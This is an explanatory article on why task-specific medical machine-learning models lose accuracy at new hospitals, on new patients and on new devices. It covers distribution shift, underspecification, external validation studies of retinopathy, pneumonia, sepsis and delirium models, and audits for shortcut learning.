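# Why task-specific medical machine-learning models fail on new hospitals, patients and devices: the underspecification explanation and the case for general-purpose pretraining

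## How a clinical model is trained, tested and moved to a new hospital

A medical machine-learning model is a computer program that estimates something about a patient, such as whether a disease is present, from data such as a photograph, a scan or laboratory results. Developers gather past cases that doctors have labelled with the answer, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs come close to those answers, so the developers don't write the rules for the estimate by hand. Many clinical models are task-specific, meaning that developers train each one on labelled cases to do a single job, such as grading one eye disease.

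Task-specific models often match specialists on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but can do much worse on a new population, scanner or clinic. One explanation, called underspecification, is that many models score equally well on data from the original hospitals but behave differently elsewhere, and ordinary training and testing cannot distinguish between them. One proposed remedy is to start with a general-purpose model already trained on large, broad datasets. Judging either idea requires some knowledge of how models are ordinarily trained and tested.

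### Training on labelled photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening clinics photograph the retina, and a grader looks for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Software now does some of this work. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, three systems have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

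*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes each step in building one such classifier. The photographs came from EyePACS, a group of screening clinics in the United States, from three eye hospitals in India and from a public research collection. The training set contained more than 1.6 million photographs of 238,610 people. Each photograph had one of five labels: no retinopathy, or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy. In the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels grow.

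These labels are human judgements, and graders disagree. Earlier studies measured agreement between graders at 0.40 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some labels were also approximate because EyePACS graders looked at three photographs of an eye together and gave the eye one grade, which the researchers attached to all three. For a smaller set of 3,737 photographs, three retina specialists graded separately and then discussed every disagreement to reach a consensus. The researchers used that set to choose settings such as image resolution.

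The model itself is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. A photograph goes in as pixel values, and for each grade a number between 0 and 1 comes out, which expresses the model's confidence in that grade. At the start of training these outputs are of little use. Training improves them by means of a loss, a formula that turns each prediction into a penalty. For classifiers the usual formula is cross-entropy: the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the confidence that the model gave to the correct label. A confidence of 0.9 in the right grade costs about 0.11, and a confidence of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training loss is the average penalty over all n training photographs:

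L(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ a photograph, yᵢ its label and ℓ the penalty. The training program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this over many batches of photographs. Developers usually stop when further training no longer improves the model's performance on photographs outside the training set. In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) tried to rebuild an earlier Google retinal model from public images and stopped training after ten passes through the data without a meaningful gain.

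Training is partly random. Some or all of the weights start at random values, and the photographs arrive in random order. A single number, the random seed, determines these choices, so training with the same data and code but a different seed produces a model with different weights. Krause and colleagues trained ten networks and combined their predictions, a common way to even out such differences.

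### What the home test measures

Before anyone uses the model, its developers test it on cases that played no part in training. In the standard version, the home test, they set aside a random portion of the original data. Krause and colleagues did nearly this, using 1,958 photographs of 998 other people from EyePACS clinics, taken from May to October 2015. The model distinguished mild or worse retinopathy from none with a sensitivity of 97.0%, a specificity of 91.7% and an AUC of 0.986.

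Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Both depend on the decision threshold, the confidence above which the clinic treats a case as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. On its home test, the model that Voets and colleagues trained had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 84.7% at one threshold, and 83.6% and 92.0% at a higher one.

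The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a patient with a 40% risk would now appear to have a 20% risk. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match how often the disease actually occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease. Calibration matters even to a clinic that never looks at the percentages, because a fixed threshold selects different patients once the scores drift up or down.

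A test at the home hospital justifies a firm claim about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a kind of contract about that performance. If the test includes 1,000 ill patients and the model flags 900 of them, its sensitivity on further patients of the same kind is very probably between 88% and 92%.

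Testing on held-out data estimates only a model's average accuracy on data of the same kind. Suppose that 2% of the home hospital's photographs come from an unusual camera, and that the model is right half the time on these and 95% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, less than one point below what it would be without the problem. The test doesn't measure accuracy on cameras that supplied none of the home hospital's photographs. It also doesn't show which features of a photograph the model relies on, as long as they predict the label at that hospital. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) makes the broader point that nothing in the standard procedure ensures that a model meets any requirement beyond accurate prediction on held-out data.

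### How one hospital's data differ from another's

A model receives an input x, here a photograph, and predicts a label y, here the grade. P(x) is how often each kind of photograph occurs, P(y) is how common each grade is, and P(y|x) is the probability of a grade given a particular photograph. Training a model with cross-entropy is meant to make its output approximate P(y|x). Distribution shift, or dataset shift, means that some of these probabilities differ between the training data and the patients on whom a clinic uses the model.

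Patient mix is the most familiar source of change. Another hospital's patients may be older, come from another ethnic group or have other eye conditions, and any of these differences changes P(x). Researchers call a change in P(x) alone covariate shift. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, cites retinopathy models whose AUC differed by more than 12% between racial groups. The gap alone does not identify the cause, because the groups may also differ in disease severity or in which clinics photographed them.

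Devices change P(x) even when the patients stay the same. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, isolated this effect neatly. At an eye hospital in southern India they photographed the eyes of 367 patients twice, once with a desktop camera and once with a portable one that had half the sensor resolution and a slightly wider view. A classifier trained on desktop photographs from EyePACS was right on 77.8% of the desktop images and 75.9% of the portable ones. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so in this case the new camera did little measurable harm overall, although on portable images the model more often called healthy eyes diseased. (One of the authors' affiliations is the company that makes the portable camera.)

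The same camera can also produce different pictures when different people use it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google researchers watched nurses use a retinopathy system in eleven Thai clinics and found that conditions on site affected how well it worked. Poor lighting, for example, led to photographs that the system could not grade, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Testing on a research dataset does not reveal this problem if someone has already removed the bad photographs.

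Labelling practice alters P(y|x) because the same photograph can receive different labels. Krause and colleagues found an example among their own specialists. The study's protocol called for referral if fatty deposits lay within one disc diameter (a standard unit of distance on the retina) of the centre of vision, but some specialists had been using two diameters. One expert would therefore refer an eye with a deposit at one and a half diameters, while another would not. If two hospitals differ in this way, no single model can match both sets of labels.

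A model can fail over time even if it stays at the same hospital. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital whose software raised alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COVID-19 brought in many patients who had fevers but not bacterial sepsis, so fever no longer predicted sepsis as it had in the training data. Daily alerts rose by 43% while true sepsis cases fell, and the hospital stopped using the algorithm.

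### The same model where disease is rare

A change in disease frequency, P(y), can make an unchanged model look broken. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where 20% are ill, and then on 1,000 people in a general screening programme, where 1% are ill.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 10 |
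| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Share of positive calls that are correct | 69% | 8% |

In the clinic, 180 of 260 positive calls are correct. In the screening programme 9 of 108 are, and a doctor who follows up the alarms will find that eleven out of twelve are false. The general formula, with f for the share of patients who are ill, is:

correct share = (sensitivity × f) / (sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f))

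Real systems behave much as the formula predicts. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of the photographs that a retinal screening system had graded at 45 sites. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. Because only 3.7% of the patients had disease that advanced, just 50.7% of its positive results were correct, close to the 51% that the formula gives.

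Calibration also gets worse. Say the model gives a photograph a score of 50% in the clinic where 20% of patients are ill. The photograph has raised the odds of disease from 1 to 4 to even odds, multiplying them by four. In the screening programme, where the odds start at 1 to 99, the same photograph raises them to 4 to 99, a risk of about 4%, but the model still outputs 50%. A hospital that knows its own disease frequency can correct the output with the same arithmetic, without changing the model. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, provided that ill patients look the same in both places and healthy patients do too.

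### When everything changes at once

In practice, moving a model to a new hospital tends to combine these shifts. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a small retinal classifier on 2,930 photographs from APTOS, a public dataset, and tested it unchanged on 1,744 photographs from another, Messidor-2. The classifier detected 92.7% of the patients who needed referral in the APTOS test and 35.0% in Messidor-2, while specificity rose slightly, from 93.9% to 96.6%.

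Referable disease was less common in Messidor-2 (26% of images against 37%), but a lower frequency alone cannot reduce sensitivity. Part of the loss occurred because the model's scores were lower on Messidor-2. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.187 on the original dataset and 0.007 on Messidor-2. Resetting it using Messidor-2 labels raised sensitivity to 67.6% but lowered specificity to 77.7%. No change of threshold could recover the rest of the loss, because the model was worse at distinguishing images with referable disease from those without it, with an AUC of 0.795 compared with 0.984 on the original dataset. Boumeshed and colleagues could not say how much of this came from the camera, the patients or the graders, all of which differed between the datasets. They also tested only one compact model on one pair of datasets. Performance does not always fall this much.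 On 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the model in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% for moderate or worse disease.

The small classifier and the one that Voets and colleagues built both began with weights from a network that had learned to name objects in ImageNet, a collection of about a million everyday photographs. This first round of training is called pretraining. It uses large, broad data, often without labels, and comes before any training for the clinical task. Fine-tuning is the further training that follows, on labelled data for one task. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) describes pretraining as producing an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers that summarise it, and fine-tuning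 as adding a small classifier that turns those numbers into a diagnosis. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that its makers intend others to adapt to many tasks. Task-specific models and models with general-purpose pretraining therefore differ partly in degree, in how much data the first round covers and how close those data are to medicine.

Some failures at a new hospital are easy to explain. If the disease is rarer there, a larger share of the model's positive results will be false alarms, because there are fewer true cases to find. If the hospital's graders define the disease differently, the model will disagree with them because it learned another definition. It is harder to explain why a model that passed its test at the original hospital misreads photographs that look a little different but that a specialist still reads correctly.

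## What happens when models are tested at other hospitals and put into use

The most direct way to find out whether a model works elsewhere is external validation, which means testing the finished model, unchanged, on data from another institution. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with neural networks that analyze chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and they knew of no earlier study that had done so in radiology. They also tested one possible reason for the drops in performance they found, which most later studies did not do.

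### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 112,120 X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one neural network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. All three had the same design and started from ImageNet weights. The researchers held out a fifth of the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai for tests at the same hospitals, and they tested every neural network on the whole Indiana collection as an outside check.

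| Training data | Home AUC | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The drop in performance was statistically significant in three of the five comparisons. The networks trained at a single hospital also scored slightly lower on the Indiana X-rays than on those from their own hospital, but these differences could easily be due to chance because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. For the network trained on both hospitals, the drop would matter a good deal in a screening clinic. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia at the hospitals it was trained on, but 23% in Indiana.

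The highest AUC in the table, 0.931, is misleading because it was measured on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH combined. On each hospital's images separately, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It could do better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried the pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from NIH. In the mixture, about nine in ten ill patients came from Mount Sinai, while four in five healthy ones came from NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, giving every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one, therefore ranks the ill patient first in nearly three-quarters of the pairs of ill and healthy patients that the AUC counts. Most of the other pairs come from one hospital and count as ties, worth half a point each. Zech and colleagues tried this rule, and its AUC was 0.861.

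A network can follow such a rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Some clues were obvious, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Other clues were spread across the image, and on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty.

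Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network sorted portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and got all 6,254 test images right. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so here too the machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

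To test whether a model that can recognise a hospital also uses that information to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Home AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
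| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on. None of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana scores look worse for the unbalanced datasets, but the uncertainty is large because there were only 39 cases. The 95% interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the highest. The improvement at the training hospitals is beyond doubt, and its cause is clear because the researchers changed only how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

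This failure is structural, meaning that the best possible model of the training data has to use a cue that fails elsewhere. When pneumonia was correlated with hospital, a model that ignored the hospital would have scored lower on the home test than one that used it. Underspecification therefore doesn't explain the failure, because it describes models that score equally well on the home test but differ elsewhere. Retraining with a different random seed would not help, but balancing the data did. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the home and Indiana scores were almost the same.

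The losses in the first table are harder to explain because so much differed between the hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. An NIH network may therefore do worse at Mount Sinai because of differences in the patients, the machines or the definition of pneumonia.

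### How often scores fall

Two reviews measured how often such losses occur in radiology. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that reported home and external results for 86 algorithms. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of the algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

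Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies from 2015 to 2019, of which 77 allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. In 60 of the 77, the loss was 10% or less.

Because the reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many studies, the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Both also combine different measures of performance. The most common task in Kelly and colleagues' collection was outlining an organ or a tumour, which researchers usually score by how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. A 6% loss of overlap doesn't mean the same as a 6% loss of AUC. Still, the overall pattern is fairly consistent, with most models performing worse at other hospitals and a minority performing much worse.

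It would help hospitals to know in advance which models belong to that minority, but Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger losses and found none. They could have missed a real pattern because the 86 algorithms covered many diseases and types of scan. Even so, a hospital reading those papers in 2022 had little evidence for predicting which models would have larger losses.

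*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a meta-analysis from the same year, suggests a milder problem. The combined AUC was 0.93 for the 15 studies that tested models on data from the original source and 0.90 for the eight that used external data. Sensitivity was lower in the external group (83% against 89%), while specificity was slightly higher. However, teams that test on external data may also build their models more carefully, and these are mostly comparisons between different models, so comparing the same model's results across datasets is a better guide.

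### Voices, scans and handwriting in Parkinson's disease

Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies on detecting Parkinson's disease from many kinds of recording. The median reported accuracy was 95.3%. Only 20 of the studies tested a model on an independent dataset, and only ten of those gave comparable results for the original and independent datasets. Performance was lower on the independent dataset in eight of the ten and higher in two.

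One of the larger drops was in a voice model, whose AUC fell from 0.98 in internal testing to 0.78 when its developers tested it on a collection of recordings left out of training. The collections were in Italian and English, so the change of language may have contributed to the drop, as may differences in microphones and rooms. A second voice model's AUC fell from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82. Handwriting models also did worse on new languages. One had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82% in internal testing, but between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data, where guessing would give 50%.

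Models that use brain MRI scans rather than voice recordings may still fail on data from elsewhere. Some performed well. One went from 96.4% accuracy in internal testing to 98.2% on scans from a hospital in Jammu, India, and another had an AUC of 0.957 on scans from a different scanner, although its developers gave no comparable internal figure. But a third fell from 96% to 67%, the largest loss of accuracy in the review.

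The test that found that large loss was too small to measure it precisely. The external set contained 40 scans, half of them from people with Parkinson's disease. An accuracy of 67% on 40 scans is compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 52% and 80%. The model almost certainly got worse, but the loss could be as small as 16 percentage points or as large as 44. Some of the models that kept their accuracy were also tested on small sets, of 42 and 73 scans, so those encouraging results are imprecise too. Yu and colleagues noted that in radiology, too, external datasets are typically smaller than internal ones.

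When a condition is rare, even a test on hundreds of patients can include too few cases to measure a model's accuracy reliably. Yesil (2026), in *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test*, describes a model from Nanjing that predicts liver injury in children with a particular kind of pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.829 in the test at its original hospital and 0.755 on 640 children at a second hospital. Only 55 of the 1,321 children at the two hospitals had liver injury. If it was equally common at both, there were about 27 cases at the second hospital and only a few in the original hospital's test, so a few children could account for much of the difference in AUC.

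### Missing studies and inflated home scores

The published results may also leave out some of the worst losses. Suppose ten teams test their models at another hospital, and five lose 2 points and five lose 12. The average loss is 7 points. If three of the teams with large losses never publish, the average in the literature is just under 5. Kelly and colleagues suspected this kind of selection because such a high proportion of the studies they found reported strong results both at the original hospital and elsewhere. Nobody can measure the missing studies directly, so the true average loss could be well above their 6%.

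Other errors exaggerate the drop in accuracy at a new hospital by inflating the score at the original one. A brain MRI scan consists of many slices. If developers divide the slices at random, some slices from one person end up in the training set and others in the test set, and the model can score well by recognising the person. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a methods study in which this mistake raised accuracy by roughly 26 percentage points. A model tested this way would appear to lose about 26 points at the next hospital even if the patients and scanner there were identical to those at the first.

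A milder version occurs when developers try many models and report only the best one. That model's score usually reflects some luck as well as real quality, and the luck does not carry over to a new dataset. Pinto Neto and Pinho used each study's best result, as reviews commonly do, and acknowledge that this may add to the optimism. The two kinds of error have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the published figures which is larger.

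### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

Tests on stored data show how well a model ranks patients. A system in daily use also has to raise alarms early enough for staff to act on them and rarely enough that staff keep paying attention. The best-documented example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes.

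Most of the independent tests that came later gave poor results. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan) gave an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

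Some of the likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's had little to do with the move to a new hospital. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so its predictions partly reflected that suspicion. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), labels that did not follow clinical criteria may also have contributed to the gap.

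Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different algorithm, addressed the earlier methodological problems and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed it at four US health systems over 227,091 hospital visits, while the first version kept running silently. Both versions scored the same patients, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Because Epic made all the changes at once, the study can't show which of them caused the improvement.

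| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The hospitals still differed a good deal after local tuning. A hospital in Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. This is one reason Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check the model on its own patients.

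The model's higher score in Ohio (MetroHealth) than in Michigan may come from the mix of patients. At Emory and MetroHealth the typical visit lasted about five hours. Many of those patients were probably never very ill, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those whom doctors admitted from the emergency department. With the same model and hospitals, leaving out the people who went home lowered the score by 0.14, more than the 0.10 that Yu and colleagues counted as a substantial loss.

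The definition of the disease matters nearly as much. US hospitals and agencies use several official definitions of sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three of them. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.85 with the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. If two hospitals report AUCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model, the difference may be due entirely to the definitions they used.

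In the study by Dutta and colleagues, no clinician saw the scores, so the model could not influence the care that later determined whether a patient counted as having sepsis. Such influence is a problem in most studies of live systems. At the four health systems in the other study, the alerts were live and the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. But the recorded frequency of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four, which suggests that any such effect was small.

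Even a well-performing sepsis model produces many false alarms, largely because sepsis is rare; the same arithmetic applies in retinal screening. At the thresholds in the table, staff would have to assess between four and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they would still miss 40% of the cases. Software that recalculates every 15 minutes can also raise repeated alerts for one patient. Wong and colleagues simulated suppressing further alerts for eight hours after the first. This reduces the number of alerts nurses must handle but doesn't change the model's predictions, so a drop in alerts alone doesn't show that the model has improved.

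Doctors who suspect sepsis often order a blood test for lactate. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for the research definition of sepsis dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of the model's measured performance came from patients whom somebody was already worried about. Other hospitals may order lactate tests earlier or later, which would make the alerts more or less useful there even if the model ranked patients equally well everywhere.

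### Photographs that a system refuses, and a software update

In the Thai clinics that Beede and colleagues visited, problems often arose before the retinopathy model made a diagnosis. The system accepted only photographs above a certain quality, and it rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. Nurses had to take the photographs in poor lighting while other patients waited. When the system rejected a photograph, the nurse had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist, sometimes a long journey away, even though the eye might have been healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads.

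This is consistent with the high accuracy that researchers have measured on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Sensitivity is measured only on the photographs that a model grades. If a system grades four out of five photographs and detects 97% of the disease in them, the result is noticeably worse for a clinic that needs an answer for every patient. Whether this counts as a failure of the model depends partly on how failure is defined. The developers chose the quality limit, and with a lower one the model would have graded some of the photographs it refused, but got some of those wrong.

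In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial algorithm on images from a regional breast screening programme in the United Kingdom. After the X-ray machines' software was upgraded, the share of women the algorithm would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

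The programme, its staff and the population it served were the same before and after the upgrade, and breast cancer doesn't triple in frequency overnight, so image processing is by far the most likely cause. Few external validations can isolate a cause this well, because moving to another hospital changes both the patients and the machines. The case also shows that a model can pass a hospital's careful local test and the result can stop applying a few months later. By contrast, Dutta and colleagues saw no drift in the sepsis model between March and August 2024, although nothing comparable to an equipment upgrade or a pandemic is on record for those months.

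### A delirium model that kept its accuracy

Some models do move successfully into use. Mount Sinai developed one to estimate the risk of delirium, which is sudden, severe confusion, in patients aged 60 and over outside intensive care. It combines data from the health record with the text of clinical notes. The developers trained it on admissions from 2016 to 2020 and tested it in live use from March 2023 to March 2024, according to OR Manager's *Study: Machine learning quadruples delirium detection* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *Mount Sinai Deploys AI Model to Improve Delirium Detection* reported that staff's monthly delirium detection rate rose from 4.4% to 17.2% after the launch.

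The hospital group then used the model, without retraining, at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 at the original hospital and 0.91 at Morningside. The model still performed well even though Morningside's patients were about three years older and differed in ethnicity, reasons for admission and rates of dementia.

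It faced less of a change in other respects, because both hospitals belong to one health system and probably share record software and note-taking habits. Changing these for a model that reads clinical notes is much like changing the scanner for a model that reads images. A hospital in another system, with its own templates and abbreviations, would be a harder test.

A larger share of alerts were correct at Morningside (25.9%) than at the original hospital (19.4%), even though the AUC was lower there. More delirium among Morningside's older patients, or a stricter threshold at that hospital, would be enough to explain the difference.

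Delirium detection at Morningside rose from 9.23% to 19.59% after the launch. The patients after the launch were about two years younger than those before, which should if anything have reduced the number of cases. Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes* explains that at the first hospital the alerts went to a specially trained team, which assessed each patient and planned treatment. Delirium is easy to overlook, so a team assigned to look for it would find more cases even with a mediocre model. The before-and-after figures therefore measure the combined effect of the model and the team.

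The same arrangement can inflate the AUC. If staff examine flagged patients more closely than others, they will confirm delirium in people with high scores and miss some of it in people with low scores, and each missed case will count as a correct prediction. The Morningside study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. Its main contribution is the finding that an unchanged model's AUC fell by only 0.03 in live use at another hospital, a kind of result that collections of failures tend to leave out.

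### From the size of a loss to its cause

When an external validation finds that a model's AUC has fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, the drop can have several causes. The new hospital may treat sicker patients, who are harder to tell apart. Its doctors may define the disease differently. The original score may have been too high because of a careless split between training and test data. The model may rely on a cue that was useful at the original hospital but is useless elsewhere, as in the pneumonia experiment. Or many models may have performed equally well at the original hospital, and the developers happened to get one that performs poorly elsewhere.

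Testing at more hospitals gives a better estimate of the loss in performance but doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Comparisons in which only one thing changes help with that. Zech and colleagues changed how pneumonia was divided between two hospitals, the software upgrade changed how mammograms were processed, and Joseph and colleagues photographed the same eyes with two cameras. Researchers can also examine what a model has learned, as they later did with models said to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

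Even these comparisons cannot show whether underspecification is to blame, because nearly all of them follow a single finished model. If that model loses accuracy at a new hospital, the result doesn't show how other models from the same training procedure would have done. If they would all have lost the same amount, the fault lies in the data or the task. If some would have kept their accuracy, the same procedure could have produced a better model, but developers had no way to pick it out using the home test. Distinguishing these cases requires training several models that tie at home and testing them all at the new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues made this kind of comparison using retinal photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

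## Audits of what failing models had learned

Researchers audit a model to find out what it responds to, by examining or altering its input images and measuring how the output changes. They look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. One example is the style of the metal tokens that appear in the corners of a hospital's images.

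### How researchers look for the cue

The most common method is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, of the pixels that most influence a prediction. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a version called expected gradients. They start from a reference image x′ and turn it gradually into the X-ray they want to explain, x. At each step they calculate how much the model's output f would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. The importance of pixel i is the average, over many steps and many reference images, of:

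(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

A pixel scores highly if it differs from the reference images and the output is sensitive to it.

A heatmap shows which regions of an image influence the model's output, but not which property of those regions matters. If the lungs are highlighted, the model may be responding to infected tissue or to the brightness of the image. A cue such as overall sharpness has no location, so no region would stand out. Some researchers also distrust heatmaps because they often fail to mark the disease. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the maps were accurate and that the models were not using signs of the disease. On 100 X-rays, they found that replacing the 10% of pixels with the highest scores changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels.

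Editing an image gives more direct evidence. If researchers change only the corner token and the prediction changes, the model uses the token. But they can test only the cues they have thought of. A clumsy edit may also change the prediction because the image no longer looks like an X-ray, so careful researchers compare it with random edits of the same size. Image-generating networks can help researchers find cues they had not thought of. Researchers train a network to turn healthy X-rays into convincing diseased ones and then look at what it altered. The network may also alter features that the diagnostic model ignores, so they have to run the altered images through that model. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a tool that modifies chest X-rays to identify shortcuts.

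Some suspected cues, such as the department that ordered the scan, are hard to edit out of an image. Researchers can instead build a test set in which the healthy and ill patients match on the suspected cue. If the model's AUC then falls to 0.5, its apparent skill came from that cue or from something closely tied to it. Matching can't account for variables nobody recorded. It can also make the task harder for a sound model, because healthy patients who resemble ill ones may be harder to diagnose.

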